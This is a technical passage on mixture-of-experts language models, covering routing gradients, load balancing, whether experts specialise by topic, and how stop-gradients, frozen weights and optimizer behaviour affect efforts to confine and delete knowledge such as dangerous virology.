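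DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, balances its experts mainly by giving each one a bias, rather than through such a loss. The layer adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting experts but leaves it out when computing gates. Training raises the bias of an underused expert and lowers that of an overused one. In the example, a bias of 0.2 on expert 2 would get it selected for the token (0.2 against 0.1), while its gate would stay at 0.475. Expert 2 would then run and get a gradient based on its own output. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar adjustment in 2013 for units that had almost stopped firing.

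A third approach lets experts choose tokens. *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines both schemes. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens, and the softmax runs over these tokens. Every expert therefore has the same load, but several experts may take the same token while no expert takes another. A token that no expert takes provides no learning signal to the experts in that layer. The choice also depends on all the tokens in the input, which is a problem for a language model that generates text one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

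Balanced loads don't guarantee that the experts differ. Do and colleagues examined ten models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and found that all of them had, to varying degrees, experts with similar or redundant outputs, which they call router collapse. When they removed a quarter of the experts from both GPT-OSS models and changed the routing, the smaller models scored higher on average than the originals.

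He and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance fell by more than 10% when they kept only the 75% of experts that the router used most often. They conclude that rarely used experts still hold knowledge the model needs. The two results are compatible, since He and colleagues chose experts by frequency of use and Do and colleagues also improved the routing. Together they suggest that rare use is a poor guide to what an expert contains.

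A developer who wants to reserve one expert for a dangerous topic has to exempt that expert from load balancing. In a model like GPT-OSS-120B, an even load gives each expert about 3% of all tokens, and texts on dangerous virology are a far smaller share of any ordinary training set. Balancing would fill the rest of the expert's capacity with other material, which would be lost if the developer deleted the expert.

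### Giving the router a better signal

Balancing spreads tokens across the experts, but it gives the router no signal about which expert would have been best. There is some evidence that trained routers are far from optimal. Do and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's average score on eight benchmarks from 48.8% to 55.2%, without any training, by mixing the trained router's scores with scores computed from the experts' weights. But they tuned the mixture on data from the tasks, which may account for part of the gain.

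To see what ordinary training leaves out, suppose that the router draws one expert at random, choosing expert i with probability p_i, and that the loss is then L_i. The average loss is the sum of p_i · L_i. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

Σ L_i · (gradient of p_i) + Σ p_i · (gradient of L_i)

Ordinary backpropagation computes the second part, the effect of the gates on the experts that ran. The first part is the effect of choosing different experts, and Liu and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts training usually sets it to zero. In *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, Gong, Sun and Li (2026) still describe the lack of signal for selection as a well-known bottleneck that worsens as the number of experts grows.

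**REINFORCE** estimates the missing part of the gradient from the loss alone. After drawing expert i, the program multiplies L_i − b by the gradient of log p_i, where b is a baseline that doesn't depend on the draw. The estimate is correct on average, and the program only has to run the experts it drew.

The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with expert 1 and 1.5 with expert 2, and their probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475. The true gradient for score 1 is +0.125, so the score should fall. With a baseline of b = 0, drawing expert 1 gives an estimate of +0.95 and drawing expert 2 gives −0.79, so almost half of the draws raise the score instead. If b equals the average loss of 1.76, the two estimates become 0.11 and 0.14. But computing that average requires running every expert, and random choices in other layers add more noise.

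Bengio and colleagues had to give the gating network a learning rate 100 times smaller than the main network's when they used this estimator. Their test error was 1.89%, against 1.60% for an ordinary ReLU gate. Gong and colleagues reduced the noise by using the average loss of the other examples in the batch as the baseline and multiplying the whole term by a factor between 0 and 1. With 128 experts and three active, the best factor lowered perplexity by 2.0 points compared with leaving the term out, while a factor of 1 raised it by about 5 points. The models had only about 3.6 million active parameters, and the factor needed a small search for each problem.

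**Straight-through estimators** treat the hard selection, in the backward pass, as if it had passed its input on unchanged. Every score then gets a gradient based on its own expert's output, as in the last column of the table above. This gradient is biased but much less noisy than REINFORCE's. In Bengio and colleagues' digit test, the straight-through estimator gave the lowest error, 1.39%.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the method needs the outputs of all the experts, which undoes the computational saving from hard routing. *DenseMixer* limits the extra computation to post-training, the shorter phase after a model's main training, where it adds one forward pass through the inactive experts. *ProbMoE* (2026) writes the router's gradient as the softmax gradient over all experts plus an extra term for the selected ones. He and colleagues compared DenseMixer with ordinary fine-tuning in ten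 combinations of model and training data, mostly on mathematics. The average score changed by between −0.1 and +5.1 points, with a mean change of about +2.

The method from He and colleagues outperformed DenseMixer in all ten comparisons. It keeps two experts active on every token, so both train on every example, though their gate values still vary. These experts are hard to remove because the rest of the model trains with them always present.

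SparseMixer, Liu and colleagues' method, estimates the missing part of the gradient from the selected expert alone, by approximating how much the loss would change if the layer's output went from zero to that expert's output. If the loss is ½(y − 3)² and the output is 2, the true change is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4. Multiplying the output by the slope of the loss at y = 2 gives −2, half the true change. Using the slope at the midpoint, y = 1, gives exactly −4.

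To get the midpoint slope, the layer has to output half its usual value during training, which doesn't match how it is used later. SparseMixer therefore does this only when the router has drawn an expert other than the one it scored highest. The method added no measurable time per update. In English-to-German translation with four to eight experts, it matched the training performance of an ordinary Switch model with about half as many updates. Translation quality improved less, with the BLEU score for eight experts rising from 27.99 to 28.12. Panda and colleagues also cite later work in which SparseMixer lagged behind ordinary top-k routing for the first 500 billion tokens.

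**Stand-in outputs.** Panda and colleagues approximate the straight-through gradient without running the inactive experts. Their Default MoE keeps a running average of each expert's recent outputs and uses it wherever the expert did not run:

y = Σ over all experts of g_i · (E_i(x) if selected, otherwise the average output of expert i)

The argument for substituting a running average of an unselected expert's past outputs is that the errors cancel on average. But the running average comes only from tokens that the router sent to that expert, and these may differ from the tokens it sent elsewhere. The average is also the same for every token, so it reflects the expert's typical output but not how the expert would have handled a particular token.

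Default MoE still reached the same perplexity as ordinary routing with 9% fewer tokens in a model with 2 billion parameters and eight experts, one of them active. After 320 billion tokens, its average benchmark score was 43.4, against 42.2 for ordinary routing. Training ran 1.85% slower at this size and 0.18% slower at 7 billion parameters. With 32 experts, the running average needed careful tuning.

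Each of these groups ranks its own method first. Default MoE beat SparseMixer over 10 billion tokens, but SparseMixer lags even ordinary routing that early in training. Gong and colleagues' method beat both, but only on very small models. There is good evidence that routers benefit from a signal about selection, but only weak evidence about which estimator would work best in models as large as those companies now deploy.

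REINFORCE, SparseMixer and the stand-in outputs don't change the expert gradient, so an expert's weights still learn nothing from a token the expert did not run on. The stand-in outputs do change the prediction, because Default MoE adds each unselected expert's average output, multiplied by its gate, to y, whereas ordinary hard routing adds nothing. The rest of the network can come to rely on that contribution, much as unit 1 came to rely on the constant output of unit 2 under the gradient mask. A developer who later deleted the expert would have to keep its stand-in or accept some damage to the rest of the model.

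## What experts come to specialise in

A router decides which experts learn from a token, but nothing in ordinary training tells it to sort by subject. If each subject nevertheless ended up in an expert of its own, a developer could look for the virology expert and delete it. Researchers use the word "specialise" for three different claims, and only the last of them would make that possible:

- Preference: the expert works mostly on one kind of input.
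- Need: the model does worse on that input without the expert.
- Clean removal: deleting the expert takes away that ability and little else.

An expert can strongly prefer a topic without holding much of the model's knowledge of it. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token, and a million tokens of text include 10,000 from virology papers. Expert 7 receives 1,000 tokens, 800 of them from virology. Virology makes up 1% of the text and 80% of this expert's work, but the other 9,200 virology tokens go to other experts. If the 800 tokens are only the brackets around citations, deleting expert 7 would leave the model's knowledge of viruses nearly intact. If its remaining 200 tokens are drug doses in ordinary medical advice, which no other expert has learned to process, deleting it would also damage an ability the developer wanted to keep.

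Removing an expert that the model needs for an ability doesn't guarantee that the underlying knowledge is removed too. Expert 7 could carry out one step required to answer virology questions correctly, while the facts themselves are stored in other experts and in the attention layers. The model would then quickly regain the ability in a relearning test.

### What learned routers sort by

In 2024 the developers of Mixtral, a language model with eight experts per layer, looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects. They found no obvious pattern, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports a similar result for a standard mixture-of-experts model trained for comparison. Grouping tokens by their routing in that model produced clusters of prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

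This is partly because the router is a single matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves this and confirms it in five models. An expert's inputs therefore share whatever the vectors encode at that depth, which is mostly the token's identity near the bottom of the network and increasingly its context further up. In the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the word "apple" goes to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrinks in later layers. Wang and colleagues also suspect that Mixtral is a special case, because its experts probably began as copies of one ordinary model.

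Experts in newer models do show preferences for kinds of text. *GigaChat Family* (2025) counted how often each expert in each layer of a Russian model ran on a text, and found that these counts alone separated texts on sports, cooking, biology and programming. This could happen without any single expert specialising in biology, since a pattern across many experts can identify a subject even if each has only a slight preference. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model measurably preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

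Fewer studies measure how much a model needs particular experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which proposes a design meant to make experts more specialised, excluded the experts that the router ranked highest and measured how much performance fell. A large drop means that the remaining experts can't replace the excluded ones, but it doesn't show that each excluded expert had only one job. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) lists this test among the early attempts to measure specialisation. Specialisation remains hard to measure on real text because nobody knows the true domains of an ordinary training mix.

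Token counts can also fail to show which experts a model needs. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts on unrelated subjects can activate nearly identical experts in the deeper layers while the model processes them. Experts that were inactive at that stage still mattered when the model generated text. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore uses separate measures for "domain experts", which are activated preferentially for a given domain, and "driver experts", which have a causal effect on the predictions. Adjusting the routing weights of either group raised accuracy by 2 to 3% on average in three models.

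### Unrelated jobs in one expert

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) is the most direct study of what an expert's inputs have in common. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so every expert handles many of them. An expert specialises in a domain such as medicine if the ones it handles are related, but if they are unrelated, its specialisations are called superposed, by analogy with how networks store several unrelated features in the same neurons.

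They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer and runs eight, and GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 and runs four. To find the fine-grained topics they used sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a token's vector as a short list of active features from a dictionary of tens of thousands or more, many of which a person can label. For each token they then computed how narrowly an expert made or missed the selection:

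margin of expert i = score of expert i − k-th highest score among the other experts

An expert runs when its margin is positive. The gradient of the margin estimates how strongly each active feature pushed the router towards that expert. Features that pushed mainly on tokens the expert received counted as its features, and each feature could belong to only one expert.

The main test used each expert's 20 strongest features. A language model described them, and the descriptions were sorted by meaning into about 50 clusters. A perfect domain expert's features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would span 16.6 on average. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The test is strict, since a field as broad as medicine could span several clusters. But that does not easily explain cases like the expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B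 that handles bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and diodes and resistors.

Two other measurements support this. Across 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including legal, scientific and code collections, most experts in GPT-OSS-20B received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total, although a few received a much larger proportion of code or scientific preprints. No single feature predicted the routing well either. In layer 12, a predictor limited to one feature per token scored 0.19, where 1 is perfect, and one with 128 features scored 0.73.

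Routing can still be partly explained, if a list of unrelated jobs counts as an explanation. A language model described each expert from its 45 strongest features, and a second model used the description to identify texts on which the expert ran. The descriptions scored 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE. A lookup of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34 respectively, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

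Lasy and colleagues suggest why a router might send unrelated topics to the same expert. Injuries and diodes rarely appear in the same text, so an expert can handle both with little interference, whereas two closely related topics would interfere more. They also discuss cases that look like clean specialisation, such as models that keep most of their coding ability with half of their experts removed, or a handful of experts whose ablation stops a model's refusals. In each case the experts contribute to the task, but no evidence shows that they do only that. *RouterInterp* itself studied routing without deleting any experts, so it does not show how much damage deleting them would do.

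*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) concludes instead that experts specialise in small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language). It describes each expert from the passages where that expert changed the residual stream most. These descriptions scored above 0.8 for most experts, but on a test where always answering "yes" scores 0.67. On the harder test from Lasy and colleagues, the same method scored 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 for OLMoE. Both accounts may be right, since an expert's strongest outputs can come from one task while the router also sends it several others. For deleting virology, an expert that closes brackets is no more useful than one that handles bruises and diodes.

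A study of individual neurons explains how experts can prefer domains without having clear boundaries. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much each one adds to the layer's output on a given kind of text, including the effect of the expert's gate. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Ablating a domain's top neurons confirmed that the model relied on them.

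Of the neurons that ranked at the top for only one domain, 66–83% were in just 13–23% of the experts. The router also favoured those experts on text from that domain. But the same experts held other domains' neurons too, so deleting whole experts is too coarse. Deleting single neurons would be more precise, but only 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. That figure somewhat understates the separation between subjects, because Zhou and colleagues counted multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject as different domains.

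### Balancing, shared experts and expert size

Load balancing can hinder specialisation by subject. A small batch contains few documents and so few subjects, and a balancing loss computed on that batch pushes the router to spread their tokens across all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved that a simplified router can balance the load only by ignoring whatever all the tokens in the batch have in common, which in a batch of virology papers would include virology. They cite earlier work in which balancing over small batches removed any difference in expert use between topics. Balancing over a large and varied batch allows tokens on one subject to concentrate in some of the experts, as long as other subjects fill the rest.

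Shared experts run on every token, so they can handle the grammar and common words that all texts need. In principle, this should leave the routed experts freer to differ from one another. Similar experts also form without being designed. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that several studies found a small group of experts that handles most tokens in every domain, with more specialised experts around it. Such a group makes dangerous knowledge harder to remove, because it also learns from the dangerous texts and can't be deleted.

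When experts are smaller and more numerous, each has to hold fewer topics. Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models and found that single neurons matched single concepts more cleanly in models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, did worse on this measure than a Qwen model that runs about 6%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. According to Lasy and colleagues, routing is more readable in models with very many experts, but this requires more experts than is efficient. Smaller experts also don't keep a topic in one place, because it can spread over more of them.

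### One expert per labelled domain

If learned routers don't sort tokens by subject, a designer can assign them by subject instead. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. They replaced every MLP in the transformer with eight experts, one per source. During training, a label on each document sends all its tokens to the matching expert, so there is no router to train and no load to balance. The attention layers and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) are shared by all sources.

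If the domain label is missing at test time, the model weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. To remove a domain, Gururangan and colleagues disabled its expert and used the other seven. They compared this with a model trained on old books instead of that domain. The figures are perplexities on the removed domain for the smallest model size.

| Domain | Expert active | Expert disabled | Never trained on the domain |
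|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling the expert removed most of the advantage of having trained on the domain, but on medical papers the model remained clearly better than one that had never seen any. The shared attention layers and embeddings were also trained on those papers, and Gururangan and colleagues say that disabling an expert does not guarantee forgetting. They report no figures for the other seven domains after a removal. During training, documents from those domains never passed through the disabled expert, which amounts to a forward mask on whole documents, so predictions on those domains had little chance to become dependent on it. Removing the expert could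 still make those predictions worse at test time, when mixing in other experts improves them. For Reddit comments in the largest model, mixing lowered perplexity from 30.6 to 28.1.

Because the experts are independent, the MLPs in each of the eight must separately learn whatever they store about ordinary English, from an eighth of the data. In the largest models, which had 1.3 billion parameters per GPU, the labelled experts did no better on average than an ordinary model without mixing (13.8 for both). They did worse on web pages, news and Reddit, the sources that overlap most with the rest. A shared MLP would have to learn the common material only once, but it would also learn from the domain that the developer wants to remove.

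### Separate training on separate data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoided the repetition in *FlexOlmo* by training the common core first. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven more datasets, they added an expert that started as a copy of the public model's MLPs, and trained it on 50 billion tokens. The public expert and the attention layers ran alongside it but stayed frozen. Everything the model learned from the news dataset, for example, is therefore in the news expert and its row of the router matrix, so deleting both removes all of it.

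The full eight-expert model averaged 52.4 over a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the score for writing news fell and the other scores barely changed. This is close to clean removal, but the result covers only one dataset and did not include a relearning test.

The frozen public expert was essential. In a smaller version with four experts, training each expert without it lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3, because the experts diverged too much to combine well. The best version of *FlexOlmo* scored 47.8, while a standard mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 with about twice the computation. At equal computation, the joint model saw half as much data and scored 46.3.

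The guarantee covers a dataset, but a developer worried about virology wants to remove a topic. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news articles from the public data before training the core. The core could have learned from any articles the classifier missed, and deleting the news expert would not undo that. Removing a dangerous topic with this design therefore still depends on filtering the public data well.

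### Experts that group themselves by topic

EMO, the model that Wang, Bhagia and Min built, needs no labels because a document usually stays on one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. The pool's size varies at random from eight experts to all 127 routed ones, so that the trained model can work with subsets of any size. The balancing loss covers many documents at once, because balancing over only a few made training unstable.

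After training on a trillion tokens, EMO's routing clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. Wang, Bhagia and Min selected the most relevant experts for one subject and discarded the rest. When they kept a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on exam questions in that subject, while the standard model lost more than 10. When they kept an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. The complete EMO model roughly matched the standard one, although it scored slightly lower on several benchmarks (for example, 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems).

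A shared expert was less clearly helpful for separation. In smaller runs with a fixed pool size, adding one raised the complete model's score on the exam questions from 31.9 to 33.6 but lowered a 32-expert subset's score from 37.2 to 36.6. The timing of the pools mattered more. When Wang, Bhagia and Min introduced them only in the last 50 billion tokens of a standard model's training, a 32-expert subset scored 38.8, compared with 41.4 for a model trained with pools throughout.

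These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject. To show that a subject can be removed cleanly, researchers would need to run the opposite test, deleting that group and keeping the rest. EMO's abilities may be at least partly localised in particular experts, since its small subsets did worse on a miscellaneous category of questions than small models trained from scratch. But the average pool contains about 67 of the 127 routed experts, so a virology paper can update more than half of them in each layer. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose switching off groups for gambling, adult content or biomedical knowledge as an alternative to filtering the training data, but leave the experiment to future work.

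## Stop-gradients and frozen weights: using a part of the network without training it

*FlexOlmo* trained each new expert alongside a public expert whose weights were frozen, meaning that the program used them in every prediction but never updated them. A stop-gradient also lets a network use something without training it, but it acts on a value passing through the network instead of on a weight. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a machine learning library, a stop-gradient around x leaves x² at 9 when x = 3 but changes its slope from 6 to 0.

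### Cutting a path or freezing a weight

The difference matters most for the layers below. Take three weights in a chain:

h1 = w1·x, h2 = w2·h1, y = w3·h2

Let x = 1, w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 3, so that h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 3. If the target is 4 and the loss is ½(y − 4)², the error at the output is y − 4 = −1. Backpropagation multiplies this error by w3 to get −3 at h2, then multiplies that by w2 to get −1.5 at h1.

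| | Ordinary training | w2 frozen | Stop-gradient on h2 | Stop-gradient on h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update signal for w3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Update signal for w2 | −6 | none | 0 | −6 |
| Update signal for w1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing a weight stops it from being updated but still lets gradients flow back through it, so freezing a later weight doesn't change the gradient w1 receives at that step. A stop-gradient on h2 leaves both w1 and w2 without a gradient, because they affect the loss only through h2.

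In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), the frozen module sits above the one in training, rather than alongside it as in *FlexOlmo*. Gradients pass through a frozen language model to train an image encoder beneath it. A stop-gradient between the two would block those gradients and leave the encoder untrained. The encoder learns to turn pictures into inputs that the language model can already use, and the combined system can answer questions about images.

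Freezing all the weights below some point has the same effect as a stop-gradient at that point. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) gives the common example of an image classifier in which only a new last layer trains. The program can then skip the backward pass through the frozen layers, which saves computation.

Transformers have several routes from a weight to the output, and a stop-gradient removes only the signal along the route it cuts. The remaining signal can push the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose h = w·x, and a block reads h from the residual stream and adds −2h to it, so that y = h − 2h = −h. With x = 1, w = 1 and a target of 0, the prediction is −1 and the error is −1. The gradient of w is −1 × (1 − 2) = +1, so training lowers w and the prediction improves. A stop-gradient on the block's output leaves only the direct route, with a gradient of −1,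 so training raises w and the prediction gets worse. A gradient mask on parameters avoids this problem because every weight it leaves trainable gets its true gradient.

### A stop-gradient that prevents collapse

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) describes a method, SimSiam, in which blocking the gradient along one path determines whether the network learns anything. SimSiam trains an image encoder without labels. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image and runs both through the same encoder to get outputs z1 and z2. A small network, the predictor, turns z1 into p1, and training makes p1 more similar to z2. Training also does this with the two versions swapped.

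SimSiam trains an encoder to give similar outputs, z1 and z2, for two altered versions of the same image. An encoder with the same output for every image would score perfectly on this task but be useless, a failure called collapse. To prevent it, SimSiam puts a stop-gradient on z2 when comparing it with p1, a prediction computed from z1, so z2 acts as a fixed target. The encoder isn't frozen, because the same weights also produced z1 and receive gradients through that branch.

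Two runs differed only in whether they used the stop-gradient. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the outputs became constant. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's outputs then got 0.1% of ImageNet images right, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With the stop-gradient, it got 67.7% right.

The stop-gradient doesn't prevent collapse without the predictor. When Chen and He removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. To see why, suppose the loss is ½(z1 − z2)², whose gradient is z1 − z2 for z1 and z2 − z1 for z2. Averaging two copies of this loss, one with a stop-gradient on z1 and the other on z2, gives each output exactly half its original gradient, so training moves toward the same collapse at half the speed. SimSiam measures similarity differently, but the argument still applies. A version that made the comparison in only one direction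 also failed without the predictor, but this argument doesn't explain that failure.

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam, like clustering methods, alternates between two problems. It improves the encoder while holding a target for each image fixed, then computes new targets with the improved encoder. Under this hypothesis, the predictor estimates the average output over all altered versions of an image. Two of their experiments fit the hypothesis. SimSiam also worked when the targets were held fixed for many steps at a time, and when a running average of each image's outputs replaced the predictor, though accuracy then fell to 55.0%. But they say the hypothesis doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse.

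*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes that the predictor helps prevent collapse by adding a component to the gradient, part of which pushes the outputs away from their common centre. For linear networks, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that minimising the original loss always leads to collapse. With a stop-gradient, or with a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target, training has other end points that are generally stable. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an even simpler model with a shared projection layer.

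Ponce and colleagues also showed that training with a stop-gradient doesn't, in general, minimise the original loss or any other smooth function. A designer who adds one therefore can't assume that the unblocked parts of the network will learn what they would have learned in ordinary training.

### Insulating a pretrained model

In robotics, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-gradient to protect a model's existing knowledge. It adds an "action expert" of 300 million parameters, which outputs continuous motor commands, to a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web. Despite the name, no router selects this expert. The action expert starts from random weights, and if its gradients reach the vision-language model, they can damage what that model has learned. The robot may then fail to follow instructions.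 For example, one robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead.

The backbone and the action expert interact only in the attention layers. Each backbone token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The action expert reads both, but the program puts a stop-gradient on them, so no error flows back to the backbone. Backbone tokens can't read from the action expert, so deleting it would leave the backbone's outputs unchanged.

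Cutting the gradient path to the backbone isn't enough, because a backbone pretrained on web data hasn't learned what robot control requires. When Driess and colleagues tested a frozen backbone, the robot scored 0% on the tasks they tried. They therefore also trained the backbone to predict the same movements as discrete tokens, as it predicts words, and continued its training on web data. Training on both forms of action required about 20% more computation.

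The fairest comparison is with joint training, which keeps everything except the stop-gradient. *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), Physical Intelligence's account of its own work, reports significance tests for two tasks, with ten trials per model. The model with the stop-gradient did better at putting items in a drawer (p = 0.049) and at folding shirts (p = 0.083), which is fairly weak evidence for the stop-gradient itself. The jointly trained model could also follow instructions well when training included web data, and the stop-gradient made the most difference when that data was left out.

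π0, an earlier model with neither the stop-gradient nor the discrete action tokens, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly at clearing a table. Another model, trained only on discrete tokens, learned as fast as the insulated one, which suggests that most of the speedup came from the tokens.

This design stops the action expert's errors from reaching the backbone, but the backbone still learns robot control from the tokens. A developer would have to drop the tokens to confine that skill to the action expert, and the failure with a frozen backbone suggests that the action expert would then learn very little. A module can hold a new ability by itself only if the fixed part of the network already supplies what the module needs.

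### Choosing where new knowledge goes

Freezing some weights forces whatever the model learns next into the others. *LoRA* (2021), a widely used method for fine-tuning, freezes all the pretrained weights and adds a pair of small matrices beside the existing ones:

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

Here W is frozen, while A reduces x to a few numbers and B expands them again. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If A reduces x to eight numbers, A and B together hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

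Removing B and A restores the original model exactly. While they are in place, they change the output for nearly every input, including inputs unrelated to the new material. The model can therefore lose old abilities even though none of its old weights has changed.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how large this loss can be and proposed an alternative. They replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For every token, each of four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys match best, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their values. The other slots get no gradient, like experts that a router leaves out, but a slot is far smaller than an expert.

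Training every slot that a new text used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve grammar or other general purposes. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from document search, which ranks words by how characteristic they are of a document:

score of slot i = share of lookups in this batch × log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those batches that used slot i. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero and has almost no chance of an update, however often the new text uses it. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is 4.6. The program updates the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment, and puts a stop-gradient on the rest of the table. This stop-gradient works as a gradient mask because it acts on stored parameters rather than activations.

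The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of 64 paraphrases. Afterwards Lin and colleagues tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

All three had learned the new facts about equally well. LoRA's 71% shows that freezing weights does little to protect behaviour, although a developer can undo the damage by removing the adapter. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the memory model started with a better score and each method used the optimizer that suited it best. Sparse memory used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the other two used AdamW. When all three used AdamW, sparse memory still forgot the least. Switching the other two to SGD made them forget less but also learn less.

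Ranking slots by raw use instead of by the formula led to more forgetting, especially when the program updated only 50 slots. The paraphrases of a typical fact and the matching question shared 100 to 500 slots, but the model often needed updates to far fewer. For the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, they shared 169 slots, and updating 25 was enough.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining, and again found minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both studies deal mostly with short facts. Which slots change depends on what each batch uses, so facts on one subject aren't grouped in one region. A developer could record the changed slots and restore their old values, but only if later facts hadn't changed the same slots.

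### Why a zero gradient doesn't hold a weight still

All these designs depend on untrained weights staying where they are, but AdamW, as noted earlier, can move a weight whose gradient is zero. For each weight w, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. With common settings, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, a step with gradient g is

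m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g and v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

change in w = −η · m/√v − η·λ·w

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits the step into a part that comes from the stored averages, a part that the current gradient adds, and the decay. Setting g to zero removes only the part that the current gradient adds.

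The effect is largest for weights that seldom train. Suppose a weight has had no gradient for so long that m and v are close to zero, and then one example gives it a gradient g. Now m is 0.1·g and √v is about 0.032·g, so the weight moves by about 3.2 learning rates, almost regardless of the size of g. At the next step the gradient is zero again, but m has shrunk by only a tenth, so the weight moves by another 2.8. If the gradient stays at zero, the weight moves by about 32 learning rates in total, nine-tenths of it during steps on other examples. *ANCORA* (2026) describes this drift in a form of reinforcement learning where about 97% of the groups of attempts give no gradient, and gives its duration as about ten steps.

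Marking a weight as frozen doesn't always stop it from changing. In the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a user posts code that freezes a weight Adam has already trained and sets its gradient to zero. The next optimizer step still moves the weight from −2.61 to −3.19.

Weight decay can move a weight that has never had a gradient. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so no error reaches A on the first step. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that decay still moves such a parameter immediately. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1, each step removes only one part in 100,000 of the weight, but 8,000 steps remove almost 8%.

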